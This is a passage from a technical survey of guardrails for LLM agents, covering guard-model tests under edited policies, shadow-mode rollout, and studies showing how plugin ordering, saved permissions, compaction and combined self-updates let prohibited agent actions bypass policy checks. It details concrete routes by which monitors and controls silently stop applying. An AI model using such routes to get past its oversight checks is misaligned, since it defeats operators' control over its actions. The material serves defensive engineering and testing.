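Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested three models with a variant of this idea. They took content that violated a policy and deleted only the rules it violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". For instance, if the shop's refund limit were deleted, a guard model should no longer object to an unapproved $80 refund.

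When the relevant rule was missing from the policy, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built for changeable policies, did so in only 36%. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three setups called almost everything safe. DynaGuard apparently needs some policy before it flags anything, but it often flags content even when the relevant rule is missing.

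The exact rates are uncertain for two reasons. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the rates include violations that a model had missed under the full policy. If the rates exclude these, the 64% for Qwen3-4B is based on a small part of the sample, because that model found few violations under the full policy. The policies in DynaGuard's test set also average almost 14 rules, so a remaining rule may overlap with the deleted one, in which case "unsafe" may be a defensible answer. Neither reason easily explains why DynaGuard did so much worse than the two versions of Qwen on the same test.

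In a second experiment, the researchers left the rules intact and changed only their order, which should make no difference.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

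DynaGuard lost more than seven points. GuardReasoner, which always reasons before its verdict, gained six, but it also changed about a third of its verdicts. An accuracy score alone may not show this instability, because some verdicts change from wrong to right. Because of the order effect, an edit to one of the shop's rules may affect the others. If the developer inserts a sentence about expiring approvals near the top of the policy, every later rule moves down a line, so she should retest some rules she hasn't touched.

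### The same image under several policies

The largest policy-flip test of this kind uses images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test cases. For example, a medical education service might permit a nude image that a family service blocks. For all but three of the images, the right answer is to block under some policies and pass under others.

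To label the cases, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote decided each fact. A program then applied the active policy to those facts. An image's label therefore changes only when a different policy gives a different result for the same facts. People who judged a sample without knowing the labels agreed with them in 88% to 90% of cases.

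Song and colleagues report single-verdict accuracy and a Policy Shift Score, which credits a model only when it correctly handles a policy change on the same image. Each image comes with more than seven policies on average instead of exactly two, so the bounds above for matched pairs don't apply directly.

| Model | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
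| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 4 performs almost like a model that ignores the policy. About half its verdicts are right, and it handles almost none of the policy changes, which is unsurprising for a model trained on fixed categories. The general-purpose models follow the policy some of the time, and newer ones may do better. The test provides little direct evidence about tool calls, where the guardrail has to read arguments and records rather than a picture.

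### Training on changed policies

PolicyShiftGuard's own score comes from training on matched pairs. After an initial round of training on randomly arranged policies, Song and colleagues gave the model the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that permits it. Besides penalizing wrong answers, they added this loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce:

```
loss = max(0, m - (s_block - s_pass))
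```

`s_block` is the model's score for "violation" under the blocking policy, `s_pass` is its score under the permitting policy, and `m` is the minimum gap the researchers want between them. A model that ignores the policy scores the same under both policies, so its loss is `m`. The loss is zero only when `s_block` exceeds `s_pass` by at least `m`.

The training carried over only partly to new policies. The larger PolicyShiftGuard model was right in 86.3% of cases from the policy families it had trained on, but in only 69.9% of cases with policies held back from training. Gemini got 78.3% of those held-back cases right. PolicyShiftGuard was still better at following changes between the held-back policies, scoring 70.4 to Gemini's 55.9.

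*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, uses a similar method for text and images, called counterfactual training. The team edits the policy for an example, perhaps by widening a rule, adding an exemption or requiring stronger evidence, and then works out the label again. Some edits reverse the label and others leave it unchanged, so the model can't learn that every edit calls for a new answer. One test combines each example with policies that do and don't apply to it. SingGuard's slow mode, which checks the rules one by one, reached 74.2% accuracy on this test, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. If the test consisted of matched pairs, that accuracy would mean SingGuard got both answers right in between 48% and 74% of pairs, so a developer using it would still have to test each important policy change.

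Li and colleagues tried to prevent their guard model, LPG, from memorising policies. They gave almost every training example a newly sampled and shuffled list of rules, and trained the model to name the rule that the content violates. LPG also reasons in ten internal steps without writing them out as text, which makes it about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

Li and colleagues evaluated LPG on a harder version of DynaGuard's test set, in which they shuffled many of the policies and deleted the violated rules from some of the unsafe examples. LPG got 72.2% right, only slightly more than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. It led by much more, 96.9% to 81.7%, on another benchmark that resembles part of its training data. Li and colleagues don't report how often LPG changes its verdict to "safe" when only the violated rule is removed, which is the test DynaGuard did worst on.

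Another approach varies the format of the training examples. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a single request, a longer conversation and a record of an agent's tool calls. They then trained a very small guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to give the same verdict on every form of a case. Training raised the model's F1 score by 18 points on DynaGuard's test set and by 61 points on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether web agents have broken written policies. The second gain is so large partly because the original model did poorly there, scoring no more than 40%. Both benchmarks use policies that were absent from training, but neither result shows whether the model changes its verdict when someone edits a rule.

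Pham and colleagues also compared guard models' stated confidence with their accuracy. For every public model they tested, the two differed by more than 30 percentage points on average on at least one unfamiliar type of input. A 30-point gap could mean, for example, that a model is 90% confident in verdicts of which only 60% are right. A threshold that the shop chose under the old policy may therefore be wrong for the new one, even if the guard model hasn't changed.

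### Learning from corrections

Sometimes nobody rewrites the policy, and developers learn what it should have said only when users complain. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) leaves the guard model unchanged and gives it a memory of rules drawn from users' corrections. A language model turns each reported mistake into a general rule in ordinary language, such as one that permits sharing public information. If similar cases have received opposite corrections, the system adds narrower rules for them. For each new case, the system adds the rules that seem relevant to the guard model's prompt.

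One correction is weak evidence for a general rule, so LiSA counts the cases that support or contradict each rule. With *s* supporting and *c* contradicting cases, it models the rule's reliability as a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution and takes a low percentile as its confidence in the rule. At the 5th percentile, for example, a rule with no contradicting cases has a confidence of 0.22 after one supporting case and 0.87 after 20. The developer can set separate confidence thresholds for rules that permit something and rules that forbid it.

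LiSA did better than both the unchanged guard model and other systems with a memory on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful agent tasks, in simulations where it received occasional corrections. Kim and colleagues report that it remained robust when 20% of the corrections were wrong. But if the shop's customers could submit corrections, many would report a refused refund as an error. These mistakes would not be random, because they would all push the guardrail in the same direction. The shop should therefore accept corrections only from its staff.

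A memory of this kind can also delay a deliberate policy change. Suppose it contains a rule that $80 refunds are fine, supported by 20 cases from before the limit was cut. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the system would keep using that rule until it had four contradicting cases. The developer should delete such rules when the policy changes instead of waiting for contradicting cases to accumulate.

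### Trying out a new version in shadow mode

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at Uber that works from two lists of descriptions, one of requests that an agent should handle and one of requests that it should refuse. A language model drafts the first list from the agent's code, tools and prompts. The team then runs the guardrail in shadow mode, where it classifies real traffic but nothing acts on its verdicts, and adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. They also look for overlaps between the two lists, because a request that fits both is hard to classify.

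On the team's own benchmark, the guardrail classified 95.9% of cases correctly, compared with 85.7% for a general language model used as a guardrail. Its false approval rate was 4.7%, compared with 25.0% for the general model. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much shadow mode contributed or how well the guardrail handles a change of policy. The guardrail checks only the user's request and the agent's final response, not the tool calls in between.

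The shop can test its new refund policy in shadow mode if it numbers each version of the policy and records that number with every verdict. For a week, version 1 decides and version 2 only logs its verdicts. The developer can work out in advance that the two should disagree on unapproved refunds above $50 and up to $100, and on larger refunds whose approval is more than a day old. Version 2 contains a mistake if they disagree about a $30 refund, and it isn't applying the new limit if they agree about an unapproved $80 refund. This is in effect a policy-flip test on real cases, and it works for all three designs.

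During that week the old limit still applies, so the shop keeps paying unapproved $80 refunds. A shadow-mode trial also can't show how the agent will react to the new refusals, because the agent never receives them. To test that, the shop needs to let version 2 decide in simulated conversations or in a small share of real ones.

When the shop switches policy versions, some refunds will be waiting for a manager and some runs will be half finished. The guardrail should apply the version in force just before the money leaves the account. Otherwise, a run that the harness saved before the switch could still pay out $80 under the old limit days later. Keeping version 1 lets the shop return to it quickly if version 2 blocks legitimate refunds.

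## Do guardrails keep working when the software around them changes?

The shop's refund policy can stay the same for a year while the software around it changes. Developers install plugins and update the harness, and managers tell the agent to stop asking about routine refunds. Any of these changes can let a refund bypass the check or delete a fact the check needs.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, tested routine changes on released software. They studied five harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Pi and LangChain's Deep Agents. They also read the source code of fourteen plugins, which are harness add-ons by independent developers, and ran ten of them. In two of the harnesses, an agent made edits that a policy plugin prohibited, even though the plugin was installed and active.

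### Looking for a missing verdict

An unchanged file doesn't prove that the policy blocked the edit, because another check may have stopped it. For each attempted edit, Xia and colleagues therefore joined the records of several programs: the agent's request, the operator's answer, the resulting change to the file, and the policy service's verdict for the same session, tool and arguments. If the file changed and the complete policy log contained no matching verdict, the edit had bypassed the policy. To rule out a crashed plugin, they also had the agent attempt a file read that the policy forbids, and the plugin blocked it.

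They used three requirements, from weakest to strictest:

- No prohibited edit takes effect.
- The policy decides before any covered edit runs, even if a person has approved the edit, and the harness enforces its prohibitions.
- The policy evaluates every edit the agent attempts, including those that another check rejects.

The strictest requirement matters for trials such as the shop's week in shadow mode, because if a manager rejects a refund before it reaches the policy, the developer never learns what the policy would have decided.

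In the main tests, a program stood in for the model and proposed the same five edits each time. The policy prohibited one, allowed two and referred two to a person. A programmed operator approved the prohibited edit whenever the harness sent it for approval.

### A mode switch that put the policy last

DeepSeek Harness lets each plugin register a callback, a function that the harness calls before it runs a tool. By default, the harness calls these functions in the order the plugins registered them. A callback can pass the tool call to the next callback or answer it, which stops later callbacks from running.

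Xia and colleagues installed a policy plugin called Governance and an approval plugin called Tool Approval, which asks the operator about each edit. Governance has an observe mode for calibration and an enforce mode. The main loss happened as follows:

1. The researchers arranged for Governance to register first. In observe mode, it evaluated the test edit.
2. They switched Governance to enforce mode, as its documentation describes. Because this changed the plugin's configuration, the harness discarded the running copy and created a new one.
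3. The new copy registered its callback at the end of the list, behind Tool Approval.
4. The agent proposed the prohibited edit. Tool Approval's callback ran first and asked the operator, who approved.
5. That answer ended the chain. The harness changed the file, and Governance's callback never ran.

The setting was supposed to make the policy binding, but it stopped the policy from applying to any edit. In the shop, Governance could include a rule, which no manager may override, against refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud. After the switch, a manager who didn't know about the investigation could approve such a refund, and the harness would pay it.

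The table shows how many edits the policy evaluated after different operations on the same two plugins.

| Operation | Edits evaluated by the policy |
|---|---|
| Fresh start in observe mode | 0 of 1 |
| Observe mode, with the policy arranged first | 1 of 1 |
| Switch from there to enforce mode | 0 of 5 |
| Fresh start in enforce mode | 0 of 5 |
| Approval plugin disabled and enabled again | 5 of 5 |
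| Next mode switch | 0 of 5 |

Disabling and re-enabling the approval plugin worked because it moved that plugin to the end of the list. The runs that scored 5 of 5 and those that scored 0 of 5 had the same plugins and final settings and differed only in the order of past operations, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the configuration. Two aspects at one join point can interfere in a similar way, but here an ordinary setting reversed the plugins' order while the program ran.

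Fresh starts failed for a related reason. The configuration file listed the policy plugin first, but according to its source code, the harness registers plugins in the order they finish loading. Tool Approval came first in all 24 starts whose order the researchers recorded. A team running a shadow-mode trial on this installation would have collected no verdicts on edits.

The harness did not report that edits were bypassing the Governance policy. Both plugins were active, the plugin manager gave no warning, and Governance still blocked the forbidden read because Tool Approval requested approval only for edits. When five commercial models chose their own actions with Tool Approval installed, the policy evaluated all 28 of their reads but none of their 28 edits.

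The quality of the agent's work didn't reveal the problem either. In a longer task, a live model added a feature to a plugin, and the result passed all 390 existing tests under two arrangements of policy and approval. After the switch, the policy evaluated all 44 of the model's edit and shell attempts under one arrangement and none of the 19 under the other.

The prohibited edits ran only because the researchers had programmed the operator to approve them. A careful person might have refused some, but the shop wants a policy that blocks such edits even when a busy manager clicks "approve" without reading.

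### A saved permission

The loss in OpenCode happened without any reordering. A plugin called Permission Reviewer applies the policy when OpenCode decides whether to ask the user for permission. According to its documentation, the plugin reviews only requests that still need an answer.

In four runs, the operator replied "always" to one of these questions, and OpenCode saved a rule that allowed edits to any file. From then on, edits counted as already allowed, so the reviewer abstained. The next edit violated the policy but took effect without a verdict. In two comparison runs, the operator replied "once", and every later edit was evaluated against the policy. Revoking the saved rule restored evaluation.

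Permission Reviewer worked as documented. The mistake was relying on it to enforce a rule that should hold regardless of consent. A manager in the shop who is tired of approving $110 refunds could make the same change with one click, and the next refund might go to an account under investigation.

The alternatives differed in which edits they reviewed and how they handled uncertain ones. Xia and colleagues changed the reviewer to also consider requests that were already allowed. It then evaluated all six later edits in each of two runs, but missed an additional edit that OpenCode's own configuration had already denied. The miss violates only the strictest requirement, since the edit never ran.

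Another published plugin, ACP, checks each call just before the tool runs, and it checked even that edit. However, when the policy required a person to decide, ACP let the edit run under the saved permission without requesting approval again. A modified version that requested approval again met all three requirements.

Saved permissions don't always have this effect. After the researchers saved a rule allowing both shell commands in the test, Claude Code's Hookify plugin, which enforces local rules, still checked both commands and denied the destructive one.

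### Labels that disappeared with the plugin

A call can also reach the policy after the facts needed to judge it are no longer available. Airlock, another plugin for DeepSeek Harness, labels the sources an agent has read by trustworthiness. Xia and colleagues gave Airlock a rule that denies edits while an untrusted source is relevant.

They then changed one setting, the place where Airlock writes its log. The harness created a new copy of the plugin, as it had done with Governance, and the labels disappeared because the old copy had kept them in its own memory. The edit that Airlock should have denied went ahead. In a related test with Airlock's built-in rules, Airlock had blocked a shell command because the model's input contained a note from an untrusted tool. After the harness re-created the plugin, the note was still in the input, but the command ran.

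A format change in DeepSeek Harness caused a different loss. The harness shortens a long conversation by summarising the older part and keeping the recent part word for word, a step called compaction. When a summary covered an untrusted source, Airlock correctly passed the source's label to the summary. But newer versions of the harness had renamed the fields that record which part of the history a summary replaces, and Airlock still looked for the old names. If the untrusted source was in the recent part, Airlock lost track of it and allowed the edit.

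Rules that exist only in the conversation can also be lost during compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, on average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two of three after the tenth. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes pinning such rules so compaction can't delete them. The label on a customer's planted comment needs similar protection.

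### Arrangements that held and repairs that held once

Xia and colleagues tested several ways to make sure every edit goes through the policy. Some used existing plugins or harness features, and the researchers wrote others themselves. The table compares a fresh start with the switch to enforce mode.

| Arrangement in DeepSeek Harness | Edits evaluated after a fresh start | Edits evaluated after the switch |
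|---|---|---|
| Governance and Tool Approval, unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Policy always registers at the front of the list | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The harness asks for consent after all the callbacks | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Approval plugin that passes the call on | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mode switch updates the running plugin | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Policy plugin repackaged as a single module | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |

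The last two rows show repairs that each worked for one operation but not the other. Updating the running plugin avoids a new registration, so the switch preserves an order that someone has arranged, but the approval plugin still registers first on a fresh start. Repackaging made the policy plugin register first in the tested starts, but the switch still moved it to the back. A developer who tested either repair only against the fault she had noticed would have thought the problem was solved.

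The first repair to Airlock failed in the same way. The researchers updated Airlock to recognize the new field names, and its labels then survived compaction. But the labels were still in the plugin's memory, so they vanished the next time someone changed the logging setting. Two other versions survived both operations in sequence. One rebuilt the labels from the harness's own history at each decision, and the other saved its observations in a journal outside the plugin.

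One version kept no labels and refused any edit when a summary didn't identify its sources. It blocked all eight edits it should have, but it was impractical because it also refused all four harmless ones.

The arrangements that held did so under certain conditions. Asking for consent after the callbacks worked in a read-only mode where every edit needs the user's permission, and live models had to request wider permission even for edits the policy allowed. It would also fail if an earlier callback ended the chain. Registering at the front worked when one plugin did it, but the researchers didn't test two plugins that both try to register first. AgentGuard, the approval plugin that passed calls on, can still end the chain when it denies a call. This is harmless for the shop unless the shop also needs the policy's verdict on rejected refunds.

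In one test, placing the policy check after the whole chain prevented every prohibited edit. But the check evaluated only four of the six attempts, because the approval plugin had already rejected the other two. Whether that is good enough depends on which of the three requirements the developer needs.

### Rejected calls and repeated work

In Deep Agents, a tool call can run without a person's approval if it skips the router that withholds rejected calls. In batched review, the operator reviews all the calls in one model response together. Deep Agents records a rejection as a message, and the router then withholds the rejected call. But LangChain lets middleware send calls straight to the step that runs tools, which skips the router. In four of six tests with this shortcut, a call ran without valid approval. Three of these calls ran before anyone was asked to approve them, and one ran after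 the operator had rejected it. When each call was instead reviewed at the point where it runs, none ran without valid approval in nine tests.

Approved work can also run twice after a pause for approval. When the researchers grouped a completed edit and a pending one into a single step, resuming the run repeated the completed edit, whether the operator approved or rejected the pending one. LangChain warns against this grouping in its documentation. When each call was a separate step with its own saved result, nothing ran twice. For the shop, grouping the calls could issue a second $40 refund every time a manager approves or rejects an action on another order.

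### Five questions about an arrangement

From these cases, Xia and colleagues derive five questions for developers to ask about any arrangement of guardrails:

- *Reachability:* Does every covered action reach the required decision before it runs? In DeepSeek Harness, edits stopped reaching the policy after the mode switch.
- *Eligibility:* Does the guardrail act on every request the rule covers? Permission Reviewer skipped requests that a saved rule had already allowed.
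- *Lifetime:* Is the information behind a decision still available and current? Airlock's labels lasted only as long as one copy of the plugin.
- *Interpretation:* Do the programs that write and read a record agree on its format and meaning? Airlock looked for field names that the harness no longer used.
- *Control:* Who can change the order, the saved permissions or the stored labels, and is it the component that relies on them?

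The first part of the reachability question applies the principle of complete mediation to a chain of separately written components. On the question about control, careful plugin authors can't prevent these losses alone because, in the main cases, the harness determined the registration order, the lifetime of each plugin copy, the permission rules and the format of the history.

The study shows that such losses occur in released software, but not how often. Xia and colleagues deliberately chose cases that combine plugins in different ways, most of the evidence on callback order comes from one pair of plugins, and the DeepSeek Harness versions were developer previews. They did reproduce the loss with other plugins. In six runs with a different policy plugin, Intutic, a configuration change put the policy last, and the prohibited edit ran after approval. The loss is therefore not specific to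 Governance, but developers still have to test their own combination of plugins.

### Updates that are safe only separately

Some agents also update themselves by saving lessons to memory, rewriting their prompts and adding tools, often without a developer reviewing each change. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two such updates can be safe alone but unsafe together. These updates change the agent rather than its guardrails, but they can undermine the testing that a guardrail's design relies on.

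In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds an account at a particular bank to the agent's memory. Neither update alone lets Bob use that account, but together they do, although nobody decided that he should.

For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran the same request in four configurations: the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. A pair was eligible only if the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with each update alone. An eligible pair failed if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates in place and the record of the run showed that the violation depended on the combination. They also tested groups of three updates, in which every single update and every pair had to be safe. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, and no attacker was involved.

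| Benchmark | Eligible pairs that failed | Eligible groups of three that failed | Pairs that failed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) | 2 of 157 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | Not analysed | 0 of 11 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) | 1 of 1,243 |

The groups of three are the strongest argument against testing updates only individually or in pairs. In 18 cases, every smaller combination had passed.

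The percentages are weak evidence about agents in general, and Zhang and colleagues don't present them as estimates of how common the problem is. All the AgentDojo pairs involve variants of one request, to calculate a refund, and the same new tool. A different tool might have produced far more failures or none. The researchers also don't report running each configuration more than once. A model that randomly misuses a new tool once in 65 runs would usually pass the test with the tool alone and then fail about 1.5% of the joint tests, even if the updates didn't interact. Their inspection of the runs reduces the risk of mistaking such random failures for interactions but may not remove it.

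Testing every combination of component versions quickly becomes impractical. If an agent has ten versions each of its memory, prompts and tools, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine versions of two or three of these components, and an eleventh version of any one of them adds 120 more.

Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that checks only the combinations of component versions that come into use. It records which versions might affect one another. After an update, it looks for possible new groups near the changed component and uses a small language model to discard the implausible ones. When all members of a group take part in the same decision, the monitor checks the agent's action before it runs. On AgentDojo, it checked 34% of actions and added about 33 seconds per task, compared with 104 seconds for checking every action. Tasks succeeded about as often with both methods.

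These results are probably optimistic, because the check applied each benchmark's own definition of unsafe behaviour. They show that the monitor usually picks the right moments to check, but not that it could recognise an unsafe action in a company that has no such definition. Even with the benchmark's definition, checking every action left one failure on AgentDojo.

In the shop, one update might tell the agent to settle every refund it calculates, and another might give it a store-credit tool that the refund limit doesn't cover. Together, these updates would let the agent pay out amounts it previously only calculated.

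### Declaring the order

The losses in DeepSeek Harness arose partly because neither plugin had a way to specify its place in the callback order. Xia and colleagues suggest that harness designers let plugins declare precedence or dependencies. They built a simple version in which the approval plugin waits for the policy plugin to register its callback. This kept the policy callback first at startup, through the mode switch, and after the approval plugin was re-created.

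*NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents that help operate simulated control rooms, applies its ten optional guardrails in a fixed order, starting with a check of where a message came from. A guardrail that stops certain alarms from being suppressed comes after an advisory model, so that overriding the model's veto can't authorise a forbidden suppression. The simulator won't start if a user enables a guardrail without another one that it requires.

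A check at startup would have caught the bad order in a fresh start of DeepSeek Harness, but not the one that the mode switch created later, so the harness has to apply the declared order every time a plugin registers. Declared order doesn't help with saved permissions or lost labels. A rule that denials override permissions doesn't help with them either, because a policy that never runs can't issue a denial.

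### Contracts between controls

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes contracts that cover both the order in which controls run and what each control passes to the next. In the paper's example, a policy gateway approves a payment to a merchant's alias, but a faulty adapter then translates the alias into an attacker's account number. The adapter's signature is valid and the payment is still of an approved type, so the checks on signature and type pass. No control has verified that the account belongs to the approved payee.

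They write the contract of the *i*-th control as

```
C_i = (A_i, G_i, P_i, M_i)
```

Here `A_i` is what the control assumes about its input, and `G_i` is what it guarantees about its output. `P_i` lists the fields it must leave unchanged, and `M_i` lists the fields it may change and the condition each change must meet. A control fits with the ones before it if their guarantees cover its assumptions. In the payment example, the adapter may replace the alias only with an account that a trusted directory has confirmed in a signed statement.

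Each control signs a receipt for its step. A verifier checks the whole chain of receipts and issues a permit for one exact action. The component that carries out the action requires that permit. Just before acting, it also checks that the policy is still current and that nobody has revoked the authority or already used the permit.

With such contracts, a skipped policy check would be noticeable because the edit would fail. If Governance's callback didn't run, its guarantee would be missing from the chain, and the verifier would issue no permit. The mode switch would have stopped the agent's work, and someone would have investigated. A lost label would also make the edit fail if the contract required that label. The contract for a component like Permission Reviewer would have to state that it covers only requests that still need an answer, which would expose the mismatch before anyone relied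 on the component.

Zheng and Yang tested their design against 2,560 attacks, made up of 20 variants of 32 kinds of fault in each of four areas of work. None had a harmful effect, and all 700 legitimate tasks went through. The best combination that left out part of the design, a policy gateway plus a permit for the final action, let 65.6% of attacks succeed because nothing connected what the gateway had approved with what the permit covered. It took a median of 7 milliseconds to produce and check the proof and carry out the action.

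These results confirm that the software implements the design, but they are weak evidence about real agents. Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company together, designed both the faults and the defence. The 20 variants differ only in details such as names and amounts, so there are 128 distinct tests, and none of them used a language model. When the researchers left one route to the outside world unchecked, 24 of the 128 faults had harmful effects again, so contracts don't remove the need to check every route (complete mediation). Contracts also require every component on the path to produce and check the same kind of record, which the plugins that Xia and colleagues tested don't do.

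A shared decision core needs less cooperation between plugins. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts all decisions about permissions and data into one program, with small adapters for DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and another harness, OpenClaw. The core keeps its own records of approvals and data sources. Each approval covers one exact request, expires, and has a limited number of uses, so it can't become a standing permission like the saved rule in OpenCode. However, six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios included at least one refusal, and in another test a rewritten parameter got past the data check. The adapters still attach to each harness's own hooks, so a plugin that ends the hook chain before the adapter runs could presumably bypass this core too.

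### Testing again after each change

Until harnesses offer such protections, the developer has to check after each change that the guardrail still runs. Ordinary logs often aren't enough for this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which existing logs of agent runs rarely included approvals and never included times. The paper proposes that the harness write a record whenever information moves, for example into a summary or memory, and that it keep approvals and the audit log in a store the agent can't modify.

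*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) automates part of the testing. The tool first sends an action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the guardrail refuses it and logs the refusal. It then runs 15 actions and compares the guardrail's records with activity observed in the operating system's kernel, to find any actions that bypassed the check. Because the set of actions is fixed, a developer can repeat the test after an update and compare the results, but the set covers only four of the 15 routes that the researchers identified.

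Even guardrails in the operating system depend on the software around them. Toyoda and colleagues tried ActPlane, a guardrail that runs inside the Linux kernel, on three kernel versions, and it loaded on only one. A routine system upgrade could leave an agent without it, though a failure to load is easier to notice than a guardrail that loads but never receives an edit.

The test has to attempt the kind of action the rule covers. Governance still blocked a forbidden read after it had stopped receiving edits, so a test with a read would have passed even though edits were no longer being checked. The shop should attempt a refund to a test account marked as under investigation after every restart, plugin change and newly saved permission. A manager has to approve the test refund, because the prohibited edits in DeepSeek Harness ran only after someone had approved them.

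## Where does the comparison with aspects hold, and where does it fail?

Researchers described fragile pointcuts and interference between aspects years before the same faults appeared in agents, so the comparison can predict some of what goes wrong with guardrails. FORGE goes further and argues that the comparison also shows how developers should secure agents.

### The mapping

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), a version of the FORGE paper, sets out the comparison in full and defines each term from aspect-oriented programming for agents. The team's blog post, *Securing AI agents* (sasylabs), also defines the terms for agents, but it gives a different definition of a pointcut.

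| Term | sasylabs | Palumbo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Join point | An action with side effects that the agent attempts | A proposed action that awaits authorisation |
| Pointcut | Tool calls and web requests | A true-or-false condition on the action and the run so far |
| Advice | Consult the monitor, then release or suppress the action | The monitor's computation of a verdict, with an optional message for the agent |
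| Weaving | Instrument the path that actions take | Put the monitor in front of every proposed action |

For the refund rule, the blog post's pointcut selects every tool call, and the advice compares the amount with $100. In the paper, the pointcut is "a refund over $100 without approval", and the advice only returns the verdict. The software behaves the same either way, but the blog post's division is more useful for a proof because a developer can show, without reading any rules, that all actions reach the monitor.

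The blog post divides the proof into two parts. Pointcut completeness means every action with side effects goes through the monitor. Advice correctness means the monitor's decision at each of those points agrees with the policy. If both hold, no action the policy forbids can run. Neither part refers to the model, so the guarantee also covers an agent that an attacker controls.

The paper has a theorem about the second part. In simplified notation:

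```
verdict(policy, recorded facts, action) = verdict(policy, true facts, action)
```

This holds if the records of the facts that matter to the verdict are sound (no recorded fact is false) and sufficient (no fact is missing). The proof is short, because the same policy applied to the same facts gives the same verdict. The theorem is useful because it specifies what a developer must establish about the records.

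The parts are less independent than in the blog post's account, where a developer can prove each one separately. The monitor's verdicts also depend on a second set of join points, where FORGE records what the agent reads and writes, so a developer has to show that two pointcuts are complete before she can rely on the advice.

### Is it the only principled design?

sasylabs calls FORGE's architecture the principled response to the problem, "not one of several defensible engineering choices". The argument works by elimination. An attacker can talk a model out of a rule in the prompt, and developers who copy the rule into every handler will sooner or later miss one. What remains is to declare the rule once and weave it in.

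The argument is sound against those two alternatives, but the shop has others. It could have the payment service enforce the limit, or keep the payment credential at a gateway. Neither requires weaving anything into the agent, and both are harder for an agent that can run its own code to bypass.

The blog post also counts middleware, decorators (functions that wrap other functions) and sidecars (programs that handle another program's network traffic) as aspects, even though they go by other names. If the term is that broad, a gateway probably qualifies too, and the claim is close to true. But then it no longer distinguishes FORGE, because LangChain's middleware and AgentSpec's rules also qualify. The comparison supports putting checks between the agent and its tools, but it doesn't settle whether to write them in Datalog or whether to record the run as a graph or a list.

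Much of the security argument is also older than aspects, and the blog post itself cites Anderson's 1972 reference monitor. Pointcut completeness is Anderson's requirement that the check always runs. Advice correctness is part of what he meant to establish by requiring a monitor small enough to analyse. His remaining requirement, that nobody can tamper with the monitor, has no counterpart among the table's terms, and FORGE's guarantee assumes that it is met.

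Aspects add modularity. One integration with a framework's tool-dispatch function covers every agent built on that framework, and the rules stay in one file. FORGE also avoids the order effects between aspects described earlier, because it evaluates the whole policy at every action and blocks the action if any rule denies it. This doesn't protect it from other plugins that handle the same call.

The design is therefore principled, but it isn't the only one. The comparison with aspects is sound to the extent that it holds despite five differences between agents and ordinary programs.

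### An agent that plans again after a refusal

When an aspect blocks an operation in an ordinary program, the program runs the error handling already in its code. When a guardrail blocks an agent's action, the model receives the refusal as part of its next input and makes a new plan, so the guardrail also affects what the agent does afterwards.

Research on aspects calls advice without this kind of influence "harmless". In *Harmless Advice* (2006), Dantas and Walker asked when the programmers of a main program can safely ignore the advice attached to it. They called advice harmless if it can't affect the program's final result. Such advice may read the program's data, write to a log, slow the program down or stop it, but it may not pass data back. Their type system, which checks the code before it runs, gives the advice a lower protection level than the main program and rejects code that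 would send a value from the lower level to the higher one. They proved that if a program finishes both with and without harmless advice, it produces the same result both times.

One of Dantas and Walker's examples stops a program that opens a file outside a permitted directory, and another stops a program that tries to create an eleventh file. Both can run at the same join point, and since neither can affect the other, two programmers could write them independently. Dantas and Walker also rewrote a collection of security policies from an earlier thesis in their language. All were harmless except one that limited network traffic by splitting outgoing data into small chunks, which changed what the program did. A similar policy that only made the program wait was harmless.

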